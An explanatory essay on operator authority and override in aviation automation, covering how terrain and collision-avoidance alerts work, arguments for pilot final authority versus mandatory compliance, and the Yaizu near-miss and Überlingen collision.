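# Operator authority and override in automated control systems, with aviation alerts as the main case

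## How terrain and collision alerts work, and what it means to have no alternative

When an airliner comes dangerously close to the ground, its crew hears a recorded voice repeat "Pull up". The voice comes from the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which guards against controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which the crew of a working aircraft unintentionally flies it into the ground, water or an obstacle. Only the pilots, not the GPWS, can move the controls, so in principle they could judge the warning mistaken and carry on. But they have only a few seconds, a duty to climb, and often no view of the ground.

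Operator authority is the operator's power to decide what an automated system does, including against the system's advice or action. An override is an operator's action that stops, reverses or exceeds what the automation is doing. Forced compliance is an arrangement that leaves the operator no practical alternative to doing what the system indicates. Engineers and regulators disagree about who should have final authority. Some would leave it with the operator, some would require the operator to follow the alert, and some would let the machine act. Train drivers, nurses and reactor operators face versions of this question, and it arises clearly with two systems on airliners, one for terrain and one for other aircraft. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each system measures.

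### What lies behind "Pull up"

The engineer Don Bateman developed the original GPWS, which US regulators made compulsory on large airliners in 1974. It depends on a radio altimeter, which sends radio waves straight down and works out the aircraft's height from the echo. Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) describes two basic modes that can lead to a "Pull up" warning. Mode 1 compares the rate of descent with the height above the ground. Mode 2 uses that height and how quickly it is shrinking, which pilots call the closure rate. An aircraft in level flight can set off mode 2 if the ground below is rising.

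Each mode has an outer and an inner boundary. When the aircraft crosses the outer one, the crew gets a caution, which consists of a light and the words "Sinkrate, sinkrate" or "Terrain, terrain". The crew is supposed to correct whatever caused it and be ready for the situation to get worse. Crossing the inner boundary triggers a warning, with a second set of lights and "Pull up" repeating until the aircraft is out of the danger zone. The crew is then supposed to climb. *Guidance Material for Ground Proximity Warning System* (2022), from the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), defines a warning as "a command". Other modes cover sinking after take-off, flying too low with the wheels or flaps up, and dropping below the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway.

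The altimeter points down, so it measures only the ground beneath the aircraft. A sheer cliff ahead produces no warning, as CAAT notes, and if the ground keeps rising behind the cliff, the warning comes only once the aircraft is over it. Modes 1 and 2 work only below 2,450 feet above the local terrain and give at most about 20 seconds' warning before impact, or less if the descent is steep or the ground is rising. Protection is also limited near airports. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so the designers made the system less sensitive once the wheels and flaps are set for landing. In that configuration, a crew descending at a normal rate towards ground short of the runway may get no warning if it has no electronic glideslope to follow.

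The enhanced version, EGPWS, arrived in 1996 and addressed both gaps by adding a stored database of terrain and runways. Regulators call both the old and new versions terrain awareness and warning systems, or TAWS. The computer takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation or the flight management system and compares its track, speed and flight-path angle with the database. Honeywell describes the calculation as two ribbons projected ahead of the aircraft, each a quarter of a nautical mile wide at the start and spreading three degrees to each side, more in a turn. If terrain cuts into the caution ribbon, typically 60 seconds before the predicted collision, the crew hears "Caution terrain". If it cuts into the warning ribbon, typically at 30 seconds, they hear "Terrain, terrain, pull up". Later software lengthened the warning to as much as 60 seconds at high speed. A separate function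 detects when an aircraft is too low for its distance from the nearest runway, even with wheels and flaps down.

A "Pull up" alert can now be based on an echo from the ground below or on a prediction from a map, and the two fail differently. The echo needs no database, while the prediction depends on accurate stored terrain and an accurate aircraft position, so interference with satellite signals has become a problem for it. A cockpit switch lets the crew turn off the map-based alerts while the older modes keep working. This gives pilots a form of operator authority, but it is of little use unless they exercise it in advance.

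### Two aircraft, two computers and two crews

TCAS II, the airborne collision avoidance system on large airliners, has a harder task because the obstacle is another piloted aircraft. It works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft's transponders, which are the devices that report identity and altitude to air traffic control. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

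The basic quantity is time. Divide the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed and the result is the number of seconds until they are closest, supposing they are on a collision course. Simple division breaks down when two aircraft drift together slowly: they can be half a mile apart and still have a minute to go, and a small turn by either would use up that minute at once. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic management organisation, TCAS II therefore shortens the distance before dividing:

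t = (r − D²/r) / c

Here r is the distance between the aircraft, c is the closing speed and D is a safety distance that grows with altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, D is 1.1 nautical miles and the system orders a manoeuvre when t falls to 35 seconds. Two jets closing head-on at 900 knots reach that threshold about 8.9 miles apart, and the correction for D makes little difference. At a closing speed of 60 knots they reach it at 1.4 miles, whereas dividing r by c alone would delay the order until 0.6 miles. The system acts only if the aircraft are also close in altitude or on course to be.

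The first alert is normally a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. It helps the crew find the other aircraft and prepare, but EUROCONTROL forbids them to manoeuvre in response. Most traffic advisories are not followed by another alert. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, with an order to change or limit the rate of climb or descent. Resolution advisories only direct vertical manoeuvres.

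To choose between a climb and a descent, the computer projects both paths for its own aircraft at 1,500 feet per minute and normally selects the one that leaves the larger vertical gap. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough room without doing so. Then it picks the mildest instruction that still provides the needed separation. Both projections assume that the pilot complies, reacting after five seconds and then accelerating vertically at a quarter of a g, so the first advisory was not calculated for a crew that spends ten seconds thinking.

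The computer repeats its calculations every second. It can strengthen the order to 2,500 feet per minute, soften it to "Level off, level off", or reverse it, as in "Descend, descend NOW". The pilot has two and a half seconds to begin a reversal. Reversals are for encounters in which the other aircraft does something unexpected. The current version, 7.1, improved them for when two aircraft chase each other up or down. It also replaced the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, wanted to make clearer.

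When both aircraft carry the system, the two computers must avoid choosing the same direction. Usually one detects the threat slightly earlier. If it selects a climb, for example, it sends the other computer a restriction over a data link that amounts to "do not pass above", and the second computer can then choose only downward orders. If both choose at the same instant and their choices conflict, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses. EUROCONTROL points out that the word "coordination" overstates this process, since each computer only sends its choice to the other, without any negotiation.

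The announcement also binds only the computers, not the pilots. A terrain warning involves one aircraft and its crew, but a pilot who descends against a climb order can make another crew's escape manoeuvre fail, because the other aircraft's order depends on the first not descending. This problem does not arise in every encounter. By EUROCONTROL's figures, both aircraft receive a resolution advisory in only about 16% of cases, and in 80% just one of an equipped pair does.

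ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, which European authorities approved in March 2025, replaces the fixed thresholds with a large precomputed table that scores each possible action for collision risk and disruption. Pilots are expected to respond in exactly the same way to both systems. Terrain warnings take priority over collision alerts, so TCAS II withdraws its orders while a terrain warning is active and for ten seconds afterwards.

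### The scale of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978 for how a person and a computer divide a decision. The wording below paraphrases the version in *Automated Driving*, a talk by the University of Tsukuba engineer Inagaki (2017). Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5 in 1998. The last column applies the scale to the systems discussed here.

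| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all | Flying by eye |
| 2 | Lists every option | |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | |
| 4 | Proposes a single option | "Pull up"; a resolution advisory |
| 5 | Carries out the proposal if the human agrees | |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes within a set time | |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and then takes it, with no time for a veto | Automatic recovery with a prior announcement |
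| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Automatic recovery without one |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it so decides | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the human | A hard limit, for the one quantity it controls |

Inagaki illustrates levels 5 to 7, which are easy to confuse, with an automated car that needs to bring itself to a safe stop. At level 5, the driver presses a button to request the stop. At level 6, the car will begin stopping in ten seconds unless the driver objects. At level 6.5, it announces that it is about to begin, and at level 7, it reports that it has already begun. Level 6.5 is for emergencies in which ten seconds is too long to wait but an unexplained movement would alarm the person inside.

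An automatic recovery counts as 6.5 or 7, depending on what the pilot sees or hears beforehand. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 and F-35 fighters flies the pull-up itself, and some Airbus airliners have an autopilot function that can fly a resolution advisory.

A terrain warning belongs at level 4, despite the word "command", because nothing happens until a human acts. The scale classifies systems by who chooses the action and who moves the controls. It does not cover what happens to a pilot who declines the proposal, how long the pilot has to decline it, or, from level 7 upwards, whether the human can undo what the machine has started. A level 4 system can therefore leave a person less real choice than a level 7 system with a good override.

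### Three ways to have no alternative

"The pilot had no choice" can mean that a rule required obedience, that there was no time to judge, or that the controls would not respond. People often confuse these problems, but each has a different remedy. An authority can change a rule quickly. Giving the pilot more time requires detecting the hazard earlier, and unresponsive controls need a redesign.

Rules govern how pilots respond to both airliner systems. EUROCONTROL states that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. CAAT says that crews must never ignore a terrain warning, though they may treat it as a caution by day, in clear conditions, if it is immediately obvious that the aircraft is in no danger. Pilots are still physically able to break these rules, but they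 take on the blame if that goes badly. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to a resolution advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

Crews also have little time to respond to either kind of alert, though how little varies. A look-ahead caution at 60 seconds leaves time to check a display and think, but a mode 1 alert usually doesn't. Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell analyzed recorded alerts and found that 89% of mode 1 alerts came below 500 feet and 67% below 200, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute covers 200 feet in eight seconds. Pilots' reaction times in the same data were most often two seconds, which is probably too short for anyone to have weighed the evidence. They were similar across types of alert, which surprised Ishihara because the team had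 expected pilots to respond faster to "Pull up" than to the rest. A collision advisory gives the crew 15 to 35 seconds, less the five allowed for reacting. The crew can't check it reliably, because the bearing on the traffic display is typically within five degrees of the truth but can be more than 30 degrees out.

Unresponsive controls come from automation that acts on the controls directly, not from GPWS or TCAS II. Such automation may apply soft protection, which resists the operator but can be overcome with extra force, or hard protection, which blocks the operator completely. For instance, a flight-control computer with a hard limit on bank angle will hold the aircraft at that angle however far the pilot moves the stick. Only hard protection literally removes the alternative. With an automatic recovery system such as Auto GCAS, the obstacle is more often time, because the pilot has only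 a few seconds to override the system while it is flying the aircraft.

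## The case for leaving the last word to the operator

People who want the operator to keep final authority usually start from responsibility. They argue that a pilot answers for what happens to the aircraft and so must be able to decide what it does. This position, usually called human-centred automation, took shape in the United States in the late 1980s, when airlines were beginning to fly aircraft with computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. David Woods set it out in a paper for a 1988 NASA workshop, published in Norman and Orlady's *Flight deck automation* (1989). Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, quotes the principle as "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation".

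In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Charles Billings (1991), a former flight surgeon at NASA, started from the premise that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for safety, and concluded that the operator must be in command. The operator must therefore be involved, which requires being informed. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, so the automation has to behave predictably. Billings added that the automation should monitor the operator too, and that each should have information about the other's intent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, later included much the same list in its human factors training manual.

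Billings credited the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) with a sharp fall in controlled flight into terrain, but worried about automation that acts without the crew understanding it. Pilots of highly automated aircraft often asked "What's it doing now?", and pilots who don't know what the automation is doing can make little use of the authority to override it. In a 1997 book, Billings attributed this problem to automation that was too complex, tightly coupled, autonomous and opaque.

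Designers still work from the same principle. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) drew fourteen design rules from 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of comments from practitioners. Under the rule "Defer to People", users must always be able to take full control, and designers must also help them resist automated advice that is wrong. An override button doesn't meet the second requirement, because a pilot who has one can still follow bad advice. Under a related rule, designers should use the least assertive technology that will do the job. The least assertive technology displays information, and more assertive kinds recommend an action, stop the user's work or, at the extreme, take over. The researchers cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts, as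 a failure to defer. The practitioners judged whether the rules were clear and usable, but nobody has yet tested whether following them makes a system safer, and the researchers call for that work.

### Events that nobody designed for

The oldest practical argument is that designers can't foresee everything. Operators therefore have to deal with situations the design didn't cover, which Jens Rasmussen and L. P. Goodstein, quoted by Inagaki, called "completing the system design". Billings cited the United Airlines DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989. One engine had broken apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew without normal flight controls. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half the people on board survived.

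Billings thought that people can pick a signal out of noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with earlier problems, and he doubted that computers ever would. His doubt now looks wrong about computers in general, but it still applies to the warning systems in today's airliners, which follow fixed rules or look up values in a precomputed table.

Sioux City is a strong reason to keep a pilot on board but a much weaker reason to let the pilot overrule "Pull up", because the designers of terrain warnings did foresee rising ground. Defending that override requires showing that the warning can be wrong and that the pilot can tell when it is.

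A computer that receives a plausible but false reading will act on it, and Jalaeian and colleagues argue that automation cannot reliably detect its own mismatch with the world. They give the example of a car with mud on its sensors that registers obstacles on a clear road. Billings gives a deadlier example from propeller aircraft. After an engine failure, a stopped or windmilling propeller causes a lot of drag, so designers added a device that sensed the loss of thrust and turned the blades edge-on to the air. In several accidents that followed, the device shut down a working engine. Billings also objected to jet engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when they detected overspeed, whether or not any other engine was running. The crew could not lock this function out, even though with one engine left they might well have preferred an overspeeding engine to none.

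It is harder to know whether the pilot can tell that the data are wrong. A crew can look out of the window by day, but at night in cloud they rely on instruments, and the moving map may take its position from the same source as the terrain warning. Billings cited incident reports in which the map showed the wrong position, and warned that the clarity of such displays "can be seductive". A pilot who dismisses a warning because the map shows a clear valley may be repeating the computer's mistake. The argument from bad data therefore supports operator authority only where the operator has independent evidence and time to look at it.

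### Responsibility and the law

The moral argument is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for something without full authority over it. This does not depend on who is better at detecting errors. Sidney Dekker, Billings's former research assistant, recalls Billings making the argument in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014), an article for air traffic controllers. Planners in the 1990s wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes, and accepted that controllers would then have to depend on software because they could not detect every conflict themselves. Billings objected that everyone would still hold the controller responsible. As Dekker tells it, Billings also considered such systems an insult to professionals, because the developers expected them to take the blame for decisions they were not trusted to make.

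This is a good objection to leaving someone with responsibility and no power, but giving the operator authority would answer it, and so would moving the responsibility to the manufacturer or the airline. Defenders of operator authority reply that responsibility rarely moves. Jalaeian and colleagues state that people are always responsible for the outcome, even while the automation is in control. That may well describe how organisations behave, but they could behave differently. An arrangement that is fair to the pilot also may not be the safest one for passengers.

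Aviation law gives the last word to the pilot. Under section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and is the final authority on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. Billings called this authority "essentially unlimited" and treated it as an axiom of civil aviation. However, it only protects the pilot from punishment. It has no effect on a flight-control computer, which can still prevent a manoeuvre that the pilot is legally entitled to make.

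The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic gives drivers a duty rather than a power. Article 13.1, as Inagaki (2011) quotes it in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, requires every driver to keep the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". A driver can hardly do that if the car does not respond to the driver's commands. Inagaki concludes that a collision warning is fully compatible with the Convention, because the driver still decides, but that a system that brakes on its own is not. Under amendments that took effect in 2016, assistance systems satisfy the Convention if the driver can override them or switch them off, or if they meet international technical standards. Japan's government and carmakers had reached a similar position by 2000 in their joint Advanced Safety Vehicle project, whose guidelines require that a driver's intervention override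 the system.

### The operator who only watches

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge described how designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks include taking over when the automation fails, which requires skills that the automation has stopped the operators from practising.

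Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while beginners overshoot, correct too far and make it oscillate. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an expert controls the process like a beginner, and does so when something has gone wrong and expertise is most needed. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has only been monitoring also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm can't do that.

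People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. According to Billings, two American crews, at Detroit and Dallas in the late 1980s, appear not to have checked the aircraft's configuration before take-off, and in both cases the automatic warning that should have caught the omission failed. Pilots had come to treat the warning, which was meant as a backup, as their main defence.

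Automation can also conceal a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge called camouflage. Inagaki describes a 1985 case in which a Boeing 747 lost power in its rightmost engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, while the pilots concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet.

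Writers often cite Bainbridge in favour of operator authority, but she established that operators need practice, not that they should have the last word. She recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. Having the last word does not make a pilot with rusty skills any safer. One of her remarks even counts against operator authority. She wrote that if an operator merely carries out the computer's instructions, the computer could just as well activate something more reliable. A pilot who must obey "Pull up" at once is uncomfortably close to being such an operator.

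Her defenders answer that the operator should have more to do. Billings favoured "management by consent", in which the automation waits for the pilot's approval before each new phase of flight. Under the more common "management by exception", it continues unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320 already required consent for one step, as it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot acted. Billings admitted that nobody knew how to keep pilots from consenting by reflex. In *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, engineers at the University of Illinois propose reversing the usual roles, so that the pilot flies while the automation "looks over the shoulder" and steps in when needed. This would keep the pilot in practice, but it would also give the machine a power to intervene. *The ironies of human factors*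 (2025), a more recent reading of Bainbridge, treats the variability of human work as an asset without which few of the usual remedies would succeed.

### Limits that a pilot can push through

Boeing's published cockpit philosophy makes the pilot the final authority for the operation of the aircraft, and the company designed its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, accordingly. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can still turn more steeply by holding the wheel against that force. The control column also becomes heavier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. Douglas chose similar soft protection for the MD-11, letting pilots override the automatic protections with extra force, whereas Airbus gave the A320 hard limits.

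The main reason for soft limits is that operating limits suit ordinary flight, and an emergency may justify exceeding them. Pilots occasionally need a violent turn to avoid another aircraft, or more power than an engine can safely give for long. Billings cited a report of an abrupt 50-degree bank that avoided a collision, although the A320's hard limit of 67 degrees would have allowed it. Billings also cited several cases in which pilots exceeded the aircraft's structural load limits, which hard limits would have prevented. Nearly all of those aircraft were damaged but recovered. These cases are better evidence for soft limits, but they don't show how many of the pilots would have got into trouble in an aircraft with hard limits.

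Billings also preferred soft limits because they let the pilot on the spot decide, whereas a hard limit leaves the final decision to a designer who made it years earlier without seeing the emergency. The rising force at a soft limit makes it unlikely that a pilot will cross it without noticing. Among fighters, the American F-16 already had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let the pilot go further as the handling gradually worsened.

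The drawback of a soft limit is that a mistaken pilot can push through it too. Inagaki reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may not stop all their errors. Billings knew of two crews who shut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engine airliner shortly after take-off, believing they were operating the electronic engine controls. Billings proposed that the automation require the crew to confirm such an action, which would still leave the decision with them. Billings conceded that the relevant emergencies are too rare for the record to show which kind of limit saves more lives.

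### The pilot who cannot act

All these arguments assume a pilot who is conscious, knows which way is up and has time to think. A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn. Billings acknowledged that no pilot can keep an aircraft level by bodily sensation alone, so a pilot who has no visible horizon or reliable instrument may steer confidently into the ground. Inagaki points out that drivers may have only seconds to react to a warning and may be distracted when it comes.

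Even an alert pilot who obeys a warning can run out of time. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 lost track of their position at night near Cali, Colombia, and descended among mountains. When the "Pull up" warning sounded, the pilot immediately raised the nose and applied full thrust. But the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, were still extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The crew had full authority to retract the speed brakes but not enough time to discover their mistake. Inagaki argues that the automation should have retracted them, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

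Human-centred designers concede that automation must sometimes act without the operator. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her example was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. For somewhat slower failures, she recommended that operators practise responses until these become automatic, to buy time for thought. The drill for a terrain warning is one such response. Billings also allowed automation to take command in situations defined beforehand.

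Supporters of operator authority also reply that a pilot can exercise it before the emergency. Where pilots will have no time to judge an automated decision, Billings wanted them either to get earlier notice, as TCAS provides with its traffic advisories, or to understand the system's rules of operation so well that they have already accepted the result. Inagaki is much readier to let machines act but sets a similar condition. Automation may take a life-saving action without being told to if the operator approved such actions in advance. The two differ over the burden of proof. Billings required designers to prove conclusively that their systems would have no failures or inadequacies before anyone considered bypassing the human. No system or pilot could pass that test, so it would exclude even a machine that failed far less often than the people it replaced.

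A machine that acts for an unconscious pilot overrules no decision, so this seems the easiest case to concede, but it is hard to recognise. A computer that gets no response to its warning cannot tell whether the pilot has blacked out or has looked outside, seen that the warning is false and chosen to carry on. Billings noted in 1991 that no monitor can distinguish a pilot's deliberate decision to do nothing from a failure to act.

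## The case for a duty to obey the alert

Aviation authorities decide before the flight how pilots should respond to "Pull up", so a pilot need not judge the warning when it sounds. The pilot flies the recovery but gives up the choice of whether to fly it. Most airline flying today follows this middle position between operator authority and automatic action.

Pilot training otherwise discourages such reflexes. In 1981 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, sent the FAA *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* on terrain warnings. The board accepted that conditioned responses are generally inappropriate in a cockpit because most situations require some analysis. It made an exception for imminent impact with the ground, when it wanted pilots to climb instantly.

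### What a crew must do after "Pull up"

Pilots learn the recovery by heart. SKYbrary's *Response to a "PULL UP" Warning* (2025), an article in an online safety reference, gives the usual sequence. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, sets take-off thrust and raises the nose, to around 20 degrees on most aircraft, until the aircraft is on the verge of a stall warning. The crew retracts the speed brakes, the step that the crew at Cali missed. If the wheels are down, the crew leaves them down at first, because opening the wheel doors adds drag and makes the climb shallower. The crew keeps climbing, even if the spoken warning stops, until the aircraft is above the minimum safe altitude for the area or the crew can see beyond doubt that it is clear of terrain.

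*Guidance for Operators on Training Programme*, a model circular from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), allows the same single exception as the Thai guidance. The exception requires daylight, clear conditions and an immediately obvious absence of danger, so it never applies at night or in cloud. The circular also defines false, nuisance and genuine alerts, but it tells crews not to sort alerts into these categories in flight, because they are meant for analysts to use afterwards.

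IATA, the airlines' trade association, divides the cases differently. Under its *Assessment of pilot response to EGPWS guidance material*, crews at night or in cloud must respond immediately to cautions as well as warnings: "Do not delay reaction for diagnosis." In daylight or in visual conditions, they take corrective action until the alert stops or the flight path is safe. The two categories overlap on a clear night, when a pilot could reasonably apply either rule. ICAO's wording avoids this problem by requiring both daylight and clear conditions.

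Some airlines' manuals add exceptions, according to SKYbrary. One covers an aircraft below 1,000 feet on a stable final approach, with the runway in sight and the landing checklist complete, if both pilots can tell immediately that there is no danger. Another covers an aircraft that is definitely above the minimum safe altitude. The second is riskier because it does not require the crew to see the ground. A crew in cloud could invoke it when their altimeter is set wrongly or they are mistaken about their position, and SKYbrary tells crews to consider both errors before they stop climbing.

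### What a crew must do after a resolution advisory

The international rule for collision alerts dates from 2003. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* require pilots to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They also forbid manoeuvring in the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL repeats both duties. The safety exception applies only to the duty to follow, so a crew that would stall if it climbed may decline to climb but may not descend instead. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take precedence over collision alerts, so one of these warnings is the clearest reason to refuse a collision alert.

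The advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions because the controller usually doesn't know about it until the pilot reports it, and may contradict it in the meantime. SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* describes the risk that pilots will mistakenly assume the controller knows the full situation and is offering a better solution. Once the pilot has reported the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance.

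IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* repeats ICAO's duties, but ends by telling pilots to follow their company's procedures, "which may differ from the above". *Resolution advisories* (2025), a short public explanation from Switzerland's aviation office, FOCA, says pilots must follow every advisory immediately and mentions no exceptions.

According to SKYbrary's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022), having the other aircraft in sight does not justify disobeying a collision-avoidance alert. Pilots may therefore sometimes trust their eyes about the ground but not about other traffic, because terrain doesn't move, while a pilot can misjudge another aircraft's path or look at the wrong aircraft.

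### Why settle the decision beforehand

Crews that check a warning before responding use up time they may need to escape. The NTSB letter followed two crashes of Boeing 727s whose crews could not see the ground. Near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978, the pilot continued descending for nine seconds while the warning sounded. The flight engineer then switched it off, mistakenly believing that someone had told him to, and the aircraft hit the water. On Tenerife in 1980, an aircraft struck a ridge five seconds after the warning began. The pilot had applied full thrust and reversed the turn, but had not raised the nose. Performance data showed that the aircraft would have cleared the ridge if he had started the steepest possible climb when the warning began.

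The Tenerife pilot reacted with the wrong manoeuvre, so that crash is better evidence for a fixed drill than for obedience itself. The board examined the procedures of twelve airlines and found that eight required an immediate pull-up, but only five of those specified how to do it. It asked the FAA to make every airline require maximum thrust and the best angle of climb without delay, unless the crew could instantly verify by sight how far the aircraft was from the terrain. It also wanted simulator training to include warnings during radar-controlled flight.

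Boeing's training department called pilots' hesitation after a warning "the delayed response syndrome". Pilots normally respond to a critical warning in one to four seconds, but flight recorders showed delays of five to fifteen seconds or longer after "Pull up". Boeing explained that early systems had produced unwanted warnings on as many as one approach in ten, so crews had learned to check their instruments first. It added that most warnings came while a controller was guiding the aircraft by radar, and crews who thought they were safe needed time to absorb the shock.

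The effect of delaying a response to a resolution advisory is easy to calculate. Suppose TCAS calls for a climb 25 seconds before the aircraft are closest. A pilot who starts after the expected five seconds, and accelerates at a quarter of a g to 1,500 feet per minute, gains about 460 feet in that time. Spending another ten seconds checking reduces the gain to about 210 feet.

Extra time would not necessarily help a crew that is lost. In controlled flight into terrain, the pilots typically believe they are somewhere safe because their mental picture of the flight is wrong. They would feel equally confident if the warning were false, so they can't judge whether it is true by how confident they feel or by checking it against that picture.

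A needless climb usually means some extra fuel, a few minutes' delay and a written report. Resolution advisories call for gentle manoeuvres. SKYbrary reports that in about two thirds of European cases, the aircraft have not significantly broken the controllers' separation minimum. Many crews that obey therefore accept a small inconvenience for protection they may not have needed. This is worthwhile as long as the manoeuvre is safe and such alerts are fairly rare.

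Ignoring a collision alert also affects the other aircraft. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) is a letter to governments about ACAS, ICAO's general name for systems such as TCAS. Its training objectives, first circulated in 1997, require pilots to learn that ignoring an advisory removes their own system's protection. It also leaves the other aircraft less protected than if the pilots' own aircraft had carried no collision avoidance system, because the restriction their system sent to the other aircraft's computer still applies.

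Regulators have time to weigh all this with accident records in front of them, while a pilot has a few seconds and perhaps a false picture of the situation. That is the argument for committing in advance. A pilot can discuss the drill, practise it and brief colleagues on who will do what, but ICAO and the airline have already chosen the rule, so the commitment is not the pilot's own.

### Two crews that followed the controller

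On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people almost collided near Yaizu, Japan. A DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet and a Boeing 747 was climbing through the same altitude. A trainee controller noticed the conflict late and told the 747 to descend. While its crew was reading the instruction back, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

The DC-10 crew obeyed TCAS and descended. The 747 also descended, because its captain could see the DC-10's contrail, judged that descending would solve the problem and believed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. According to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022), the trainee's instructor then tried to tell the DC-10 to descend as well, but used a call sign that belonged to no aircraft there. The instructor also told the 747 to climb, but got no response.

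Visibility was excellent and each crew had the other aircraft in sight. They swerved at the last moment and passed about 130 feet apart. The jolt injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. Investigators calculated that if the 747 had followed its climb order, it would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest point, some 2,000 feet above where the aircraft actually passed each other. They also found that nothing in ICAO's provisions, Japanese regulations or the company's manuals told pilots to put TCAS ahead of the controller. Eleven days before their report of 12 July 2002, the same conflict between TCAS and a controller had killed 71 people over Überlingen, in southern Germany.

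The aircraft at Überlingen were a Tupolev Tu-154M, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. They were approaching each other at right angles, at night, both at 36,000 feet. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) traces much of the danger to the control centre in Zurich. One controller was working two stations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from the radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

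Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in command, ordered the descent before the transmission ended. As the pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

A copilot with no official duties on that flight, sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots, pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" asked the copilot. The controller cut the discussion short by repeating the instruction, then wrongly told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. When TCAS ordered a faster climb eight seconds before impact, the copilot spoke up again, but the Tupolev was still descending.

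The 757's captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He disconnected the autopilot within two seconds of TCAS's order to descend and reached the required rate of descent after twelve seconds. When TCAS ordered a faster descent, he complied. The crew could not report the manoeuvre for 23 seconds, partly because the Tupolev and the controller were using the frequency, and the controller did not take in the report when it came. That version of TCAS could reverse its orders, but not while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these were for much of the descent. They collided at 34,890 feet.

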